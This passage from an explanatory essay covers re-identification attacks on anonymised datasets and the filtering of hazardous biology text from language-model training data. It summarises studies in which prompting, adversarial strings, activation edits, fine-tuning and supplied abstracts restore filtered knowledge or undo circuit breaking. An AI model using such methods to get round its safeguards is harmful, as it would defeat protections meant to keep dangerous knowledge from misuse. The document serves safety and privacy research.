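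Harvard and MIT made such a guess when they published records of 476,532 students from their online learning platform, EdX. Lawyers and specialists in statistics and privacy oversaw the work, which had to comply with the American law on student records. The universities made 17 overlapping sets of columns 5-anonymous, one set at a time. A typical set consisted of gender, birth year, country, and a student's enrolment and number of forum posts in one course. Cohen combined the sets and found that 33,925 students, or 7.1%, had a unique combination of values. Some of them might not really have been unique, because many students had left out their gender or birth year. After Cohen allowed for every possible value of the missing details, 9,125 students were still unique.

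The publishers had not counted course certificates as quasi-identifiers, although EdX was working with LinkedIn at the time to let students display them on their profiles. Cohen paid $119.95 for a month's use of a LinkedIn search tool, looked for 135 students with distinctive records, and matched three of them. The data showed that each had enrolled in a course and not completed it. Cohen's ethics board did not allow contact with the students, so nobody confirmed the matches, but Cohen was 90% to 95% confident in them. Harvard and MIT replaced the dataset with a heavily redacted one after Cohen reported the problem.

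The replacement did nothing about copies that people had already downloaded. Narayanan and Felten (2014) point out in *No silver bullet* that users install a software patch because it protects them, whereas people who already have a dataset have no reason to exchange it for a safer and less useful one.

### A guarantee that holds for any attacker

Under the differential privacy limit given earlier, changing one person's record multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε. This holds whatever the attacker knows, so the publisher does not have to guess which details are quasi-identifiers. It also limits how far a release can change anyone's beliefs about one person's record. Suppose an attacker knows every record in a library's data except Rosa's, and thinks it equally likely that she did or did not borrow a certain novel. The release can multiply the attacker's odds by at most e^ε,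 so the attacker can become at most 52.5% sure of the answer with ε = 0.1, and at most 73% sure with ε = 1.

Losses from separate releases add up. Suppose the library makes one release with loss ε₁ and another, using fresh random noise, with loss ε₂. The probability of a particular pair of results is the product of their separate probabilities. Changing Rosa's record multiplies one of these by at most e^ε₁ and the other by at most e^ε₂, so it multiplies the product by at most e^(ε₁ + ε₂). Ten releases with ε = 0.1 each therefore have a total loss of at most 1. The two clinics' tables had no such limit, and together they revealed Rosa's condition. Ganta and colleagues show that the guarantee also holds whatever outside information an attacker has, including tables that someone else anonymised by a weaker method.

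Protecting people this way makes the published figures less accurate. A standard way to protect a count is to add random noise with an average size of 1/ε, if one person can change the count by at most one. With ε = 1, the published number of people who borrowed a novel is wrong by one on average, which hardly matters. But suppose the library publishes a count for each of 1,000 novels and keeps the total privacy loss at 1. It must then use an ε of 0.001 for each count, and the average error rises to 1,000 borrowers per novel in a town of 5,000 people. If it published counts for ten genres instead, the average error would be 10. More efficient methods exist, but no method can publish unlimited detail accurately at a fixed privacy loss.

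According to Cohen, differential privacy also sacrifices the one-to-one correspondence between a dataset's rows and real people. Users of anonymised data value that correspondence. Netflix's contestants, for example, worked from each real subscriber's ratings.

A company can also adopt differential privacy with an ε so large that the guarantee means little. Narayanan and Shmatikov call this "differential privacy theater" and give the example of Apple, whose system allowed an ε of 16 per day when other researchers examined it. Scholars usually regard an ε of about 1 as acceptable. Because risk grows with e^ε, Narayanan and Shmatikov put Apple's at over a million times the recommended level (e^16 is about 3.3 million times e^1). In the library example, an ε of 16 would allow the attacker to go from 50% to 99.99999% certainty, and over a week the total would reach 112. These figures are upper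 limits, so an attacker might learn far less from Apple's data, but the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

### How often do attacks succeed?

Every attack so far shows that someone could identify people in a particular dataset, but there is much less evidence on how often this happens. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011) made the most cited attempt to find out in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*. They screened about 1,500 articles and found 14 attacks in which someone had actually re-identified people, excluding simulations and risk estimates.

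| Attacks | Number | Average share of records re-identified | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14 | 26% | 5% to 48% |
| On health data | 6 | 34% | 0% to 74% |
| On health data that met a recognised standard | 1 | 0.013% | not given |

El Emam and colleagues used the standards in HIPAA, the American health privacy law. One option, Safe Harbor, requires the publisher to remove 18 kinds of detail, including names, full dates and all but the first three digits of most ZIP codes. The other requires an expert to determine and document that the risk of re-identification is very small. Only two of the 14 datasets met either standard. They concluded that the evidence was too weak to show whether good de-identification works, and that most of the attacks had succeeded against data that was not properly de-identified.

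The 26% is hard to interpret because the attackers had different aims. The review records the AOL case as one person out of 657,000 and the Massachusetts case as one out of 135,000, but Sweeney and the reporters were not trying to identify everybody. An expert witness in a court case over a cancer registry, by contrast, tried to identify 20 patients and got 18 right. An average of these results doesn't estimate the risk to a typical person in a typical dataset. Only 11 of the 14 studies gave the number of records needed to calculate a percentage, and the highest percentages came from small databases.

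The 0.013% comes from a single, more careful test. *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012) describes how the US health department had a team of statisticians use a commercial database of personal information to try to re-identify patients in about 15,000 hospital records that met the Safe Harbor rules. The hospitals checked the suspected matches and confirmed two. Even under very cautious assumptions about what an intruder might know, the estimated risk was below 0.22%.

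Published attacks may also be unrepresentative. El Emam and colleagues note that failed attacks are less likely to be published, which would make the average too high. But successful attackers with bad motives have reason to keep quiet, which would make it too low. The review mentions an anecdote about a banker who matched loan applications against a cancer registry to find borrowers who were ill. Researchers carried out 11 of the 14 attacks, and a Canadian broadcaster carried out another. *Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports* describes how the broadcaster matched a government record of a drug reaction with published obituaries, identified a 26-year-old woman who had died while taking the drug, and contacted her family.

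El Emam had an interest in the outcome because he founded Privacy Analytics, a company that works on de-identification, as he and his co-authors added in *Correction* (2015). His interest does not change the counts, which anyone can check against the original studies, but it is a reason to look closely at how the review decided which data had been "properly" de-identified.

Later work has not settled how often re-identification attacks succeed. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (2025) still relies on the 2011 review for its figures on health data. It adds that researchers have described no further methods of attack on data held in a secure system that restricts access and stops users from bringing in other data. *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data* (2026) searched for studies published up to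 November 2024, but it looked for factors that make attacks succeed and favoured verified re-identifications, so the studies it collected could not show how often attacks fail.

### Was the governor a typical case?

Barth-Jones argues that the Massachusetts case became famous for the wrong reason, because publicity, rather than the voter list alone, made the match to Weld secure. The list covered only about 55% of the people in Cambridge. Weld was the only man on it with his birth date and ZIP code, but an unregistered man could have shared both. From the 174 men of Weld's age in that ZIP code in the 2000 census, Barth-Jones calculates a 62% chance that nobody did, or 66% if there were only 150 such men. Newspapers had reported Weld's hospital stay, tests and diagnosis after he collapsed at a graduation ceremony in May 1996.

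The 62% looks too low because the calculation includes all the other men of Weld's age, although the voter list had already shown that none of the registered ones shared his birthday. About 35% of the city's adults were missing from the list. If the same was true of men his age, about 61 men could still have shared his birthday, and the chance that none of them did is about 85%.

One further detail can also remove most of the doubt about a match. If the attacker knows something that only one man in ten shares, the chance that nobody else fits rises from 62% to about 95%, even if all 174 men are still possible. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) developed a statistical model to estimate how likely such matches are to be right when a dataset is incomplete. Cohen cites their work but did not apply it to EdX, because the model requires random omissions and the publishers had tended to leave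 out unusual and very active students.

Narayanan and Felten reject the objection. They write that Sweeney needed only Weld's birth date, sex and ZIP code, and could have found them elsewhere if he had not registered to vote. She could then compare the medical record with what the public knew about him. Barth-Jones largely agrees that this was enough to identify Weld, but argues that an attacker would seldom know so much about a patient chosen at random, or even know that the patient was in the file. Weld was also unusually easy to single out in an area full of students. Only about 6% of the thousand or so 20-year-old men in his ZIP code had a birth date that none of the others shared.

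The rules have changed since then, partly because of Sweeney's work. Under Safe Harbor, the file would have shown only Weld's year of birth and the first three digits of his ZIP code, which he shared with about 7,300 other men. Sweeney estimated in 2007 that year of birth, sex and a three-digit ZIP code would single out only 0.04% of Americans. That estimate does not cover an attacker who knows more than those three details, such as a colleague who also knows about an operation and a broken arm.

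### The argument over rates

In 2014 Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, and Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, published a defence of de-identification. ITIF's *Setting the Record Straight* (2014) summarises their case. They argued that commentators had exaggerated the research and that properly de-identified data was much less risky than headlines suggested. They worried that this exaggeration would lead organisations to withhold useful data or not bother to de-identify it.

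As evidence of low risk, they noted that Narayanan and Shmatikov had re-identified only two of 480,189 Netflix subscribers, or 0.0004%. Narayanan and Felten replied that nobody had tried to identify the rest. They compared this to a video of someone defeating a car's security system, which should not reassure the owners of the other 999,999 cars of that model.

El Emam and Arbuckle answered in *De-Identification* that a method for breaking a security system works every time, whereas re-identification is a matter of probability. If one record in 100 is identifiable, finding it does not expose the other 99. That distinction is correct, and the two IMDb matches alone would be weak evidence that other subscribers were at risk. But in the simulations, a handful of approximate ratings singled out nearly every record, which suggests that most subscribers were at risk.

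A dispute over one medical dataset shows why the two sides could not agree on the risk of re-identification. The Heritage Health Prize was a $3 million contest to predict patients' future health from past insurance claims. El Emam's team de-identified the data and estimated the chance of re-identifying a person at 0.84%. The organisers then asked Narayanan to attack the data before they released it. He calculated that an attacker could single out up to 12.5% of the patients, about 15 times El Emam's estimate.

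The gap came from different assumptions about what an attacker would know. El Emam's team had assumed, among other things, that the attacker would not know the order of a patient's medical events, which Narayanan found implausible for a friend or relative. Narayanan's attacker knew the year of each visit and seven of the patient's diagnosis codes. About a quarter of the patients had that many codes, and half of those patients were unique. El Emam and Arbuckle found it equally implausible that an attacker would know seven codes, since most patients couldn't list seven of their own. They also said that Narayanan had not identified anybody, and that very few patients matched when they compared the data with California's hospital records. Narayanan agreed that there seemed to be no large public database to match against, and that El Emam's team had probably done the job as well as anyone could.

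A re-identification rate therefore depends on both the dataset and the attacker. Either figure could be right for some attacker, and a new public database of hospital visits could make both out of date. A health department can still use such estimates to choose between two ways of blurring ZIP codes, by comparing them against the same hypothetical attacker, so Narayanan and Felten's conclusion that the estimates are meaningless goes too far in that case. But a publisher can't use them to guarantee that a release will stay safe once people outside its control have copies.

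The two sides disagreed less about which data are hard to protect. According to Narayanan and Felten, Cavoukian and Castro accepted that records with very many details per person may need legal restrictions on access as well as de-identification, and that mobile phone location histories are very difficult to anonymise. In one study of such histories, four random points singled out 95% of people, and making the data coarser hardly helped. Narayanan and Felten replied that most interesting datasets now have this much detail about each person.

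The second premise of the argument from precedent is therefore true of some releases and not others. The details left in the Netflix ratings were usually enough to identify the person behind a record, and those in the EdX data were enough to identify thousands of students. In a table with only a birth year, a sex and a large region, the details are hardly ever enough.

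## How do filters for hazardous text work, and do filtered models resist attack?

The argument from precedent also depends on how filters behave. The most detailed public evidence comes from a study by O'Brien and colleagues, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They built a filter for biology text, trained some models on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, and then tried to restore the missing knowledge to the filtered models. All of that knowledge came from published research and served as a proxy for hazardous knowledge.

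### How the filter sorts documents

O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter using 24,453 scientific papers that specialists had labelled as containing proxy knowledge, along with 66,360 papers on general biology for contrast.

The first stage is a word list. The team gave 15,231 of the proxy papers to a language model, Llama 3.3, and asked it for technical terms that would rarely appear in ordinary text. They then asked it to confirm that each term was relevant on its own, and dropped terms that appeared too often in general biology papers. That left 6,178 terms. A document containing fewer than two of them stays in the corpus without further checks, as about 92% of the documents in the main corpus did.

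The second stage is a classifier, a much smaller language model that the team trained on 198,184 labelled documents. The specialists had labelled only scientific papers, but the same facts could appear in a lecture or an exam, so the team had Llama rewrite some of the papers in those forms and added ordinary web pages. The classifier estimates the probability that a passage contains proxy knowledge. If that probability is above 1.05% for any passage, the filter deletes the whole document.

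The study focuses on two versions of the filter. The *strong filter* skips the classifier and deletes every document with two or more listed terms. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main corpus and 9.36% of those in the final stage of training, which uses a mix with more scientific papers and more questions and answers. The *weak filter* treats the main corpus the same way, but in the final stage it deletes a flagged document only if the classifier confirms the flag, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%. The team replaced the deleted documents with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of science about the same.

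Building and running the filter took only 0.83% as much computation as training one model, even when the classifier checked the flagged documents in both stages of training.

Suppose the text includes a leaflet from a doctor's surgery about the winter flu jab. It explains that the jab is an inactivated vaccine, which can't give anyone flu, and that memory B cells help the body recognise the virus later. "Inactivated vaccine" and "memory B cells" are both on the word list, so the first stage flags the leaflet. If it is in the main corpus, both versions of the filter delete it at once. If it is in the final-stage mix, the strong filter deletes it and the weak filter passes it to the classifier. The weak filter would then keep the leaflet if it scored 0.004 but delete it if it scored 0.02, even though a score of 0.02 means the leaflet is 98% likely to be harmless. A shorter leaflet that mentioned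 only the vaccine would have stayed in without reaching the classifier.

The weak filter deleted some real documents that had even less to do with biology. The team's samples include a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament cut short by the Covid-19 pandemic, a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, and a discussion among programmers about how to stop rivals from reverse-engineering their software. The filter also removed English-to-French translation exercises, perhaps because the classifier was trained only on English text.

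In tests on labelled documents, the word list caught 98% of those with proxy knowledge. Its precision was 58% on the specialists' collections and 44% once the team had added web pages. (The French example earlier used the 98% and the 44%.) Nobody has labelled the training corpus, where precision was probably much lower. When the team raised the classifier's threshold to 0.5, so that a document had to be more likely than not to contain proxy knowledge, the two stages together removed 0.94% of the main corpus. If about that share of the corpus contains proxy knowledge, about nine in ten of the documents the word list removed from it were harmless.

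### A test that rewards guessing

The team's biology questions came from a public test called WMDP. Each of the 1,273 questions has four answers to choose from, so random guessing scores 25% on average. But O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so a model can score well above chance without knowing any biology.

To find questions with shortcuts like this, the team showed three other language models the answer choices without the questions. The models still scored between 50% and 55%. All three chose the right answer to 405 questions, whereas independent guessing would have produced only about 20 such questions. The team dropped those 405 and kept the other 868 as a fairer test.

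They also made a second test, which hides the options. An evaluation program shows the model a question followed by one of the four answers, and calculates how probable the model finds each token of the answer. It does this for all four answers and gives each one the score

(1/n) × Σ log p,

where n is the length of the answer and the sum runs over the probabilities p of its tokens. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by the length stops short answers from winning merely because they are short. If length is measured in tokens, a one-token answer with a probability of 0.1 scores −2.3. A four-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.3 scores −1.2 and beats it. The team left out 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers, so this test has 1,076 questions.

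A filtered model might also score badly because the filter removed practice questions along with the biology text. To check, the team trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on nearly 99,000 more multiple-choice exercises. Both gained about 2 percentage points on the 868-question test, so lack of practice does not explain the gap between their scores.

### What the filtered models had missed

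Each 6.9-billion-parameter model took the last 50 billion of its 550 billion training tokens from the final-stage mix. The filtered models saw a little of their text more than once to make up the same total. O'Brien and colleagues report these scores:

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: all 1,273 questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Biology: the 405 shortcut questions | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
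| Biology: the other 868 questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Biology: options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as chance with the options hidden but better than chance with the options shown, either because they retained some of the knowledge or because some shortcuts remained.

The strong filter lowered the score by 24 points on the shortcut questions but by less than 9 on the others. A model that was only spotting long answers would not have lost that much on the shortcut questions, so many of them probably tested knowledge too. Someone who knows the subject can sometimes recognise the one true statement among four without seeing the question. The 868-question test may therefore understate how much knowledge the filter removed.

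The general tests show little damage from filtering. On MMLU, which covers subjects from law to physics, the unfiltered model scored 44.9%, the model with the strong filter 43.2% and the model with the weak filter 44.8%. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from a test in which the model guesses the last word of a passage. The team acknowledges that deleting so much text may have effects that standard tests do not detect.

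The unfiltered model also scored low on biology. With the options hidden, it scored 36%, while Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size trained on far more text, scores 46%. The filter could therefore lower the unfiltered model's score by only about 11 points before it reached chance.

### Anthropic's 33% reduction

In August 2025, the same month O'Brien and Casper's team first released its study, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published a similar experiment. Their filter covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they also measured its effect with WMDP questions.

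Anthropic compared six ways of finding harmful documents. The method that used the least compute counted names from a list, and one of those that used the most asked a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to judge each document. Anthropic had no labelled documents for testing, so it had Claude write some by answering harmless and harmful questions. Claude sorted these best, with an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1). A much smaller model that Anthropic had trained on labelled examples scored 0.94 and used little enough compute to scan the whole corpus.

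Chen and colleagues also tried a filter that used the small model and Claude in two steps. A model trained on the resulting corpus scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suggest this was because real web pages differ too much from the documents Claude had written. The word list's 98% recall may not hold on the training corpus either, because it was also measured on a test set.

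With the small model alone as the filter, accuracy on the harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. That is a drop of 2.9 points, or about 9% of the original score, but Chen and colleagues report a 33% reduction. They count only the part of each score that is above the 25% expected from guessing:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67.

The filtered model kept 67% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, so it lost 33%.

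A multiple-choice result can reasonably be described by the share of questions a model can answer without guessing. If that share is k and the model picks at random among four options on the rest, its expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. An accuracy of 33.7% without the filter then means that k is about 11.6%, and 30.8% with the filter means about 7.7%, so the filter has reduced the share by about a third.

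The 33% reduction is sensitive to small errors, though, because the unfiltered model had only a small advantage. Chen and colleagues give each accuracy a margin of 0.4 points, and at the extremes of those margins the reduction would be 25% or 41%. The 33% also comes from just one of several filter thresholds they tried.

The choice of test affects the result even more. For O'Brien and Casper's weak filter, the same formula gives a reduction of 42% on all the biology questions, 51% with the shortcut questions removed and 84% with the options hidden, all for the same pair of models. Comparing Anthropic's 33% with any of these figures therefore can't show which team had the better filter, especially as the teams also used different models and covered different topics.

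Chen and colleagues found that filtering at their chosen threshold caused no significant loss of performance on prose, code, mathematics or general knowledge, including harmless chemistry and biology. They did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the harmful knowledge, and left that question to future work.

### Attacks by prompt and by fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues tested this, and compared filtering with a safeguard called *circuit breaking*. Developers apply circuit breaking by training a finished model to scramble its internal calculations when a forbidden topic comes up. Earlier research had found circuit breaking the most tamper-resistant safeguard of its kind.

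Some attacks change only what the user types. When the team put 16 solved questions before each new one, the filtered models revealed less than the unfiltered model but more than the models with circuit breaking. The team also used a program to search for strings of characters that would draw out correct answers. Filtering resisted these strings better, on average, than circuit breaking did.

Another attack alters the numbers inside a model while it is running. This raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount, but it failed when the answer options were hidden. The team suspects that the attack made the models better at multiple-choice questions in general, without restoring any knowledge of biology.

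Fine-tuning is the main worry for open-weight models. The team trained each model twice on the specialists' proxy papers, for a total of 305 million tokens in about 10,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the parameters after 16 extracts. This was a demanding test of filtering because the WMDP questions came from the same papers, which gave the models an advantage in answering them.

The models with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little of this training. The filtered models also improved but were still noticeably below that level at the end. The longest comparable attack the team found in earlier research ran for 3,000 steps, and most ran for far fewer. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't change the filtered models' biology scores.

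Other research supports the contrast between filtering and safeguards added later. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) found that none of several well-known unlearning methods could prevent a model from relearning the material once the attacker had tuned the training settings. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that, during fine-tuning, the effects of filtering last longer than those of unlearning.

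An attacker might instead fine-tune a model on the documents the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with the 80,000 removed documents that their classifier scored highest. For the same number of tokens, these documents restored less knowledge than the specialists' papers did. The team expects the difference to shrink if an attacker has everything the filter removed.

In their summary, O'Brien and colleagues call a filtered model tamper-resistant if it still scores below the unfiltered model after an attack. A model could meet this standard even after recovering most of the missing knowledge. The team does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data, and hopes only that it will stop people who have little data.

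Later studies instead measure how much fine-tuning a filtered model needs to match an unfiltered one. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) did this for models that learn from protein sequences instead of text, and found that fine-tuning could restore the filtered ability completely. Developers may be able to increase the amount of fine-tuning needed. *DETER* (2026) tested this on models with about a billion parameters, using ordinary medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. When developers actively suppressed the topic during pretraining as well as filtering the data, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as with filtering alone.

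### Giving the model the missing facts

A user can also put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a Claude model write 1,000 new multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of proxy papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant one. Filtering had removed the facts without harming the models' ability to use a passage of text.

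Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted attacks that put the abstract in the prompt, because circuit breaking disrupts a model's handling of the topic wherever the information comes from. But fine-tuning can undo circuit breaking, and no combination of defences in the study withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

The same ability could be useful to a developer that keeps a model on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a developer could train a filtered model, put the sensitive papers in a separate database, and let the model consult that database only when serving trusted users, such as vetted biologists.

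In these attacks, the attacker has to provide papers or abstracts that already contain the missing facts, whereas the attack on Netflix's data revealed ratings that the attackers did not already know. The model may still save the attacker a great deal of work by explaining or applying the missing facts, but those facts did not come from the text that survived the filter.

### Two things that did not work

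O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching their models false biology. They had Claude rewrite the specialists' papers in two ways. One version replaced names and numbers with plausible errors that a non-expert would not notice. The other scrambled the content more thoroughly and filled it with misplaced references to school-level cell biology. The team then mixed these documents into the final stage of training.

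The false documents slightly slowed relearning on the multiple-choice test, but otherwise they were no better than filtering alone. They often raised the models' scores on the biology questions, even though entirely false text should not teach true facts. The team attributes this to the models' familiarity with the vocabulary, which helped them exploit weaknesses in the questions. If so, some of the apparent recovery after fine-tuning on real papers may also reflect better guessing. The team also suspects that Claude's errors did not form a coherent set of false beliefs, because Claude rewrote each document separately.

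Filtering seems to work less well against bad behaviour than against specialist knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues attacked 1.7-billion-parameter models that another research group had trained, one of them on text filtered for toxic and other harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into answering harmful requests, and it complied more readily when the prompt contained examples of such answers. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that a model can be abusive, or try to comply with a harmful request, without precise knowledge, whereas a technical fact comes from a small number of documents that a filter can remove. The models they tested this on were small.

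### Is this much resistance enough?

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not much in absolute terms. Anyone who can run 100 steps already has the equipment and skill to run more. The full attack took 34 chip-hours (17 hours on two Nvidia H200s), while training one of the models took about 15,600 chip-hours on the slightly less powerful H100.

O'Brien and colleagues think that good data may be harder for an attacker to obtain than computing power. WMDP's questions and document collections cost its creators more than $200,000. From this, they suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of expert time to put together a useful set of papers. They add that truly dangerous material could be much harder to collect than a proxy for it, but that nobody yet knows how much the quality of the data affects such an attack.

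The $200,000 is only a rough guide, because it also paid for test questions and for topics other than biology. Much of the work on biology was choosing papers that were already public, and a classifier can do some of that cheaply. The experiment with the 80,000 deleted documents partly supports the team's view, because the documents the classifier chose worked less well than those the specialists chose. But that classifier had learned from the specialists' labels, which an attacker might not have.

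The team was sometimes less cautious in public. In a University of Oxford announcement (2025), Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That claim is too strong, because fine-tuning did raise the filtered models' scores.

Developers have since begun to filter much more capable open-weight models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese company Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the model's weights. O'Brien (2026) worries that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution and that the 2025 study may have painted "a too rosy picture". O'Brien now argues that filtering alone cannot make open-weight models safe, because attackers can fine-tune them on relevant data or put such data in the prompt.

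O'Brien has also changed position on how much a model can help someone who already has the information. According to a footnote in the study, a model with a search tool would probably add little, because the person could use the search tool directly. O'Brien now thinks this relied too heavily on the chatbots of 2025, and gives the personal example that someone who already knows how to program can still get a great deal of help from AI agents that run experiments day and night.

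## Can a model work out removed knowledge from the text that remains?

The attacks that restored knowledge to O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models worked by supplying documents that contained the missing facts. The argument from precedent implies that a model could recover such facts from the surviving text alone. It might learn them from scraps of unwanted material in documents the filter accepted, or from reworded or partial copies of deleted passages. It might also infer a fact that no document states by combining several others. Only this kind of inference would support the argument, because scraps and copies are text that the filter missed.

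### French in an English corpus

GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, learned some French from a corpus that OpenAI had tried to keep in English. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) describe the corpus as about 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web documents, from which they had removed pages in other languages. They still tested translation, prompting the model with example pairs of English and French sentences followed by a new sentence to translate.

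Radford and colleagues scored the results with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the words and phrases of a translation match those of a human translation. GPT-2 scored 5 when translating into French, slightly worse than a method that swaps each word for its nearest equivalent. It scored 11.5 when translating into English, which they attribute to its strong command of English. That beat several systems designed to learn translation without paired examples, but the best such system scored 33.5.

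Radford and colleagues had not expected GPT-2 to translate at all, so they ran language-detection software on the corpus. It found 10 megabytes of French, or one part in 4,000. This was about 500 times less than researchers normally used to teach a system French, but at six bytes a word it is still about 1.7 million words. The examples they print come from English pages that quote some French and translate it. In one, a speaker complains about the word "perfume" and prefers "parfum". A filter that accepts or rejects whole pages would keep such pages.

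A similar share of unwanted text may have survived the biology filter described earlier. If just under 1% of that corpus contained proxy knowledge and the word list caught 98% of it, about one part in 5,000 remained. Yet the filtered models did no better than chance when the answer options were hidden. One likely reason for the difference is that almost any French page contains the same common words and verb endings, so each leftover page reinforces the others. Specialist papers mostly report different facts, so training on one teaches a model little about the rest. Leftover text is therefore more likely to restore a broad skill, in a crude form, than a particular technical fact.

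### Copies that no longer match

The simplest filter deletes a passage wherever it appears word for word. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) tested this filter by training each model twice.

1. They trained a model on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages.
2. They gave it the first 25 tokens of every document and noted where it produced the next 25 exactly. Their main model, with 1.6 billion parameters, did this for 151,598 passages.
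3. They deleted those 50-token passages everywhere in the corpus.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text and repeated the test.

The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages. One, from a website about surnames, contained questions about the origin and coat of arms of the Irish McSweeney family. The site seems to use the same wording for every surname, so the model could have learned the pattern from other families' pages. Another was a standard definition of dyslexia, which many pages probably quote with small differences. Liu and colleagues picked a few of the completed passages at random, searched the corpus for similar text, and found near copies of every one.

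They also tried stricter filters, which delete any stretch of text that shares a run of n tokens with one of the passages. With n = 5, the new model completed only about 1% of the passages, mostly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. But this filter removed 31% of the corpus, compared with 1.6% for n = 10. Each 50-token passage contains 46 runs of five tokens, so the filter searched for up to 7 million runs, many of them everyday phrases.

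The 40% applies only to passages that the first model had memorised, and models mostly memorise text that appears many times. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with another model and found that many of the memorised passages were software licences and other boilerplate. An unusual technical passage would have far fewer near copies. In models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues also found no case where the model had done more than borrow from similar text or continue an obvious pattern.

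In another experiment, they fine-tuned finished models on damaged copies of texts about 250 tokens long that the models were very unlikely to have seen. In one version, each token in each copy had an independent 50% chance of being replaced with a random token. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could then reproduce the original word for word. The damaged copies resemble the two releases of the message to Colin Powell, in which the American government blacked out different passages. If each copy hides a random half of the words, the chance that 20 copies all hide a particular word is about one in a million.

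Real documents more often contain short excerpts than copies with random gaps. When the damaged copies kept only unbroken excerpts of 25 tokens, the models mostly failed to join them, and with excerpts of 100 tokens only some succeeded. Liu and colleagues also point out that they needed the complete text to make the damaged copies. Larger models generally did better at this task, but the share of deleted passages that models completed in the retraining experiment stayed fairly stable as model size increased.

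In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much an altered copy of a passage adds to a model's memory of that passage. They continued training four models on text that included invented 100-token passages and altered copies of them. They then measured how reliably a statistical test could tell from a model's output which passages it had been trained on, and calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect. If ten altered copies have the same effect as 6.5 exact ones, each altered copy counts as 0.65 of an exact copy.

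A copy with 10% of its tokens replaced counted as 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, depending on the model, and one with half its tokens replaced counted as 0.13 to 0.19. Paraphrases by other language models counted as 0.13 to 0.34, with higher values for those that kept more of the original wording. Every set of copies included one intact original, so these figures measure how much altered copies strengthen a memory, not whether they could create it alone.

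Near copies are common in real corpora. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a public corpus whose makers had already removed nearly identical documents. A passage that appeared 1,000 times word for word also had, on average, about 4,000 versions that differed from it by 14 edits or fewer.

But hazardous text is dangerous because of its content, which a model can learn from a paraphrase without memorising the original wording. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) show how much a model can learn this way in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. They had a language model reword the questions in MMLU, the general-knowledge test, so that a search for matching runs of text no longer found the originals, and they also made a Chinese version. They trained Llama 2 models on these questions, then tested the models on the original English ones.

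| Model | Before this training | Trained on reworded questions | Trained on Chinese translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 45.3% | 82.0% | 74.3% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 54.8% | 85.9% | 80.9% |

The models learned the answers from text that shared little or no wording with the test. But they trained on the reworded questions 16 times and on nothing else in that stage. A paraphrase in a pretraining corpus might appear only once among billions of other sentences, so it would probably have a much smaller effect.

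Filters for hazardous text can catch paraphrases as well as exact copies. A word list would still flag a paraphrase that kept the technical terms, and a classifier might flag one that didn't. A translation or an account in plain language would be more likely to get through.

### Facts that no document states

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could infer a censored fact from hints scattered across its training documents. In their best-known experiment, the hidden fact was the identity of a city. They gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos each a random number, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 25,225 short questions and answers about the distances and directions between these numbered cities and others identified by name.

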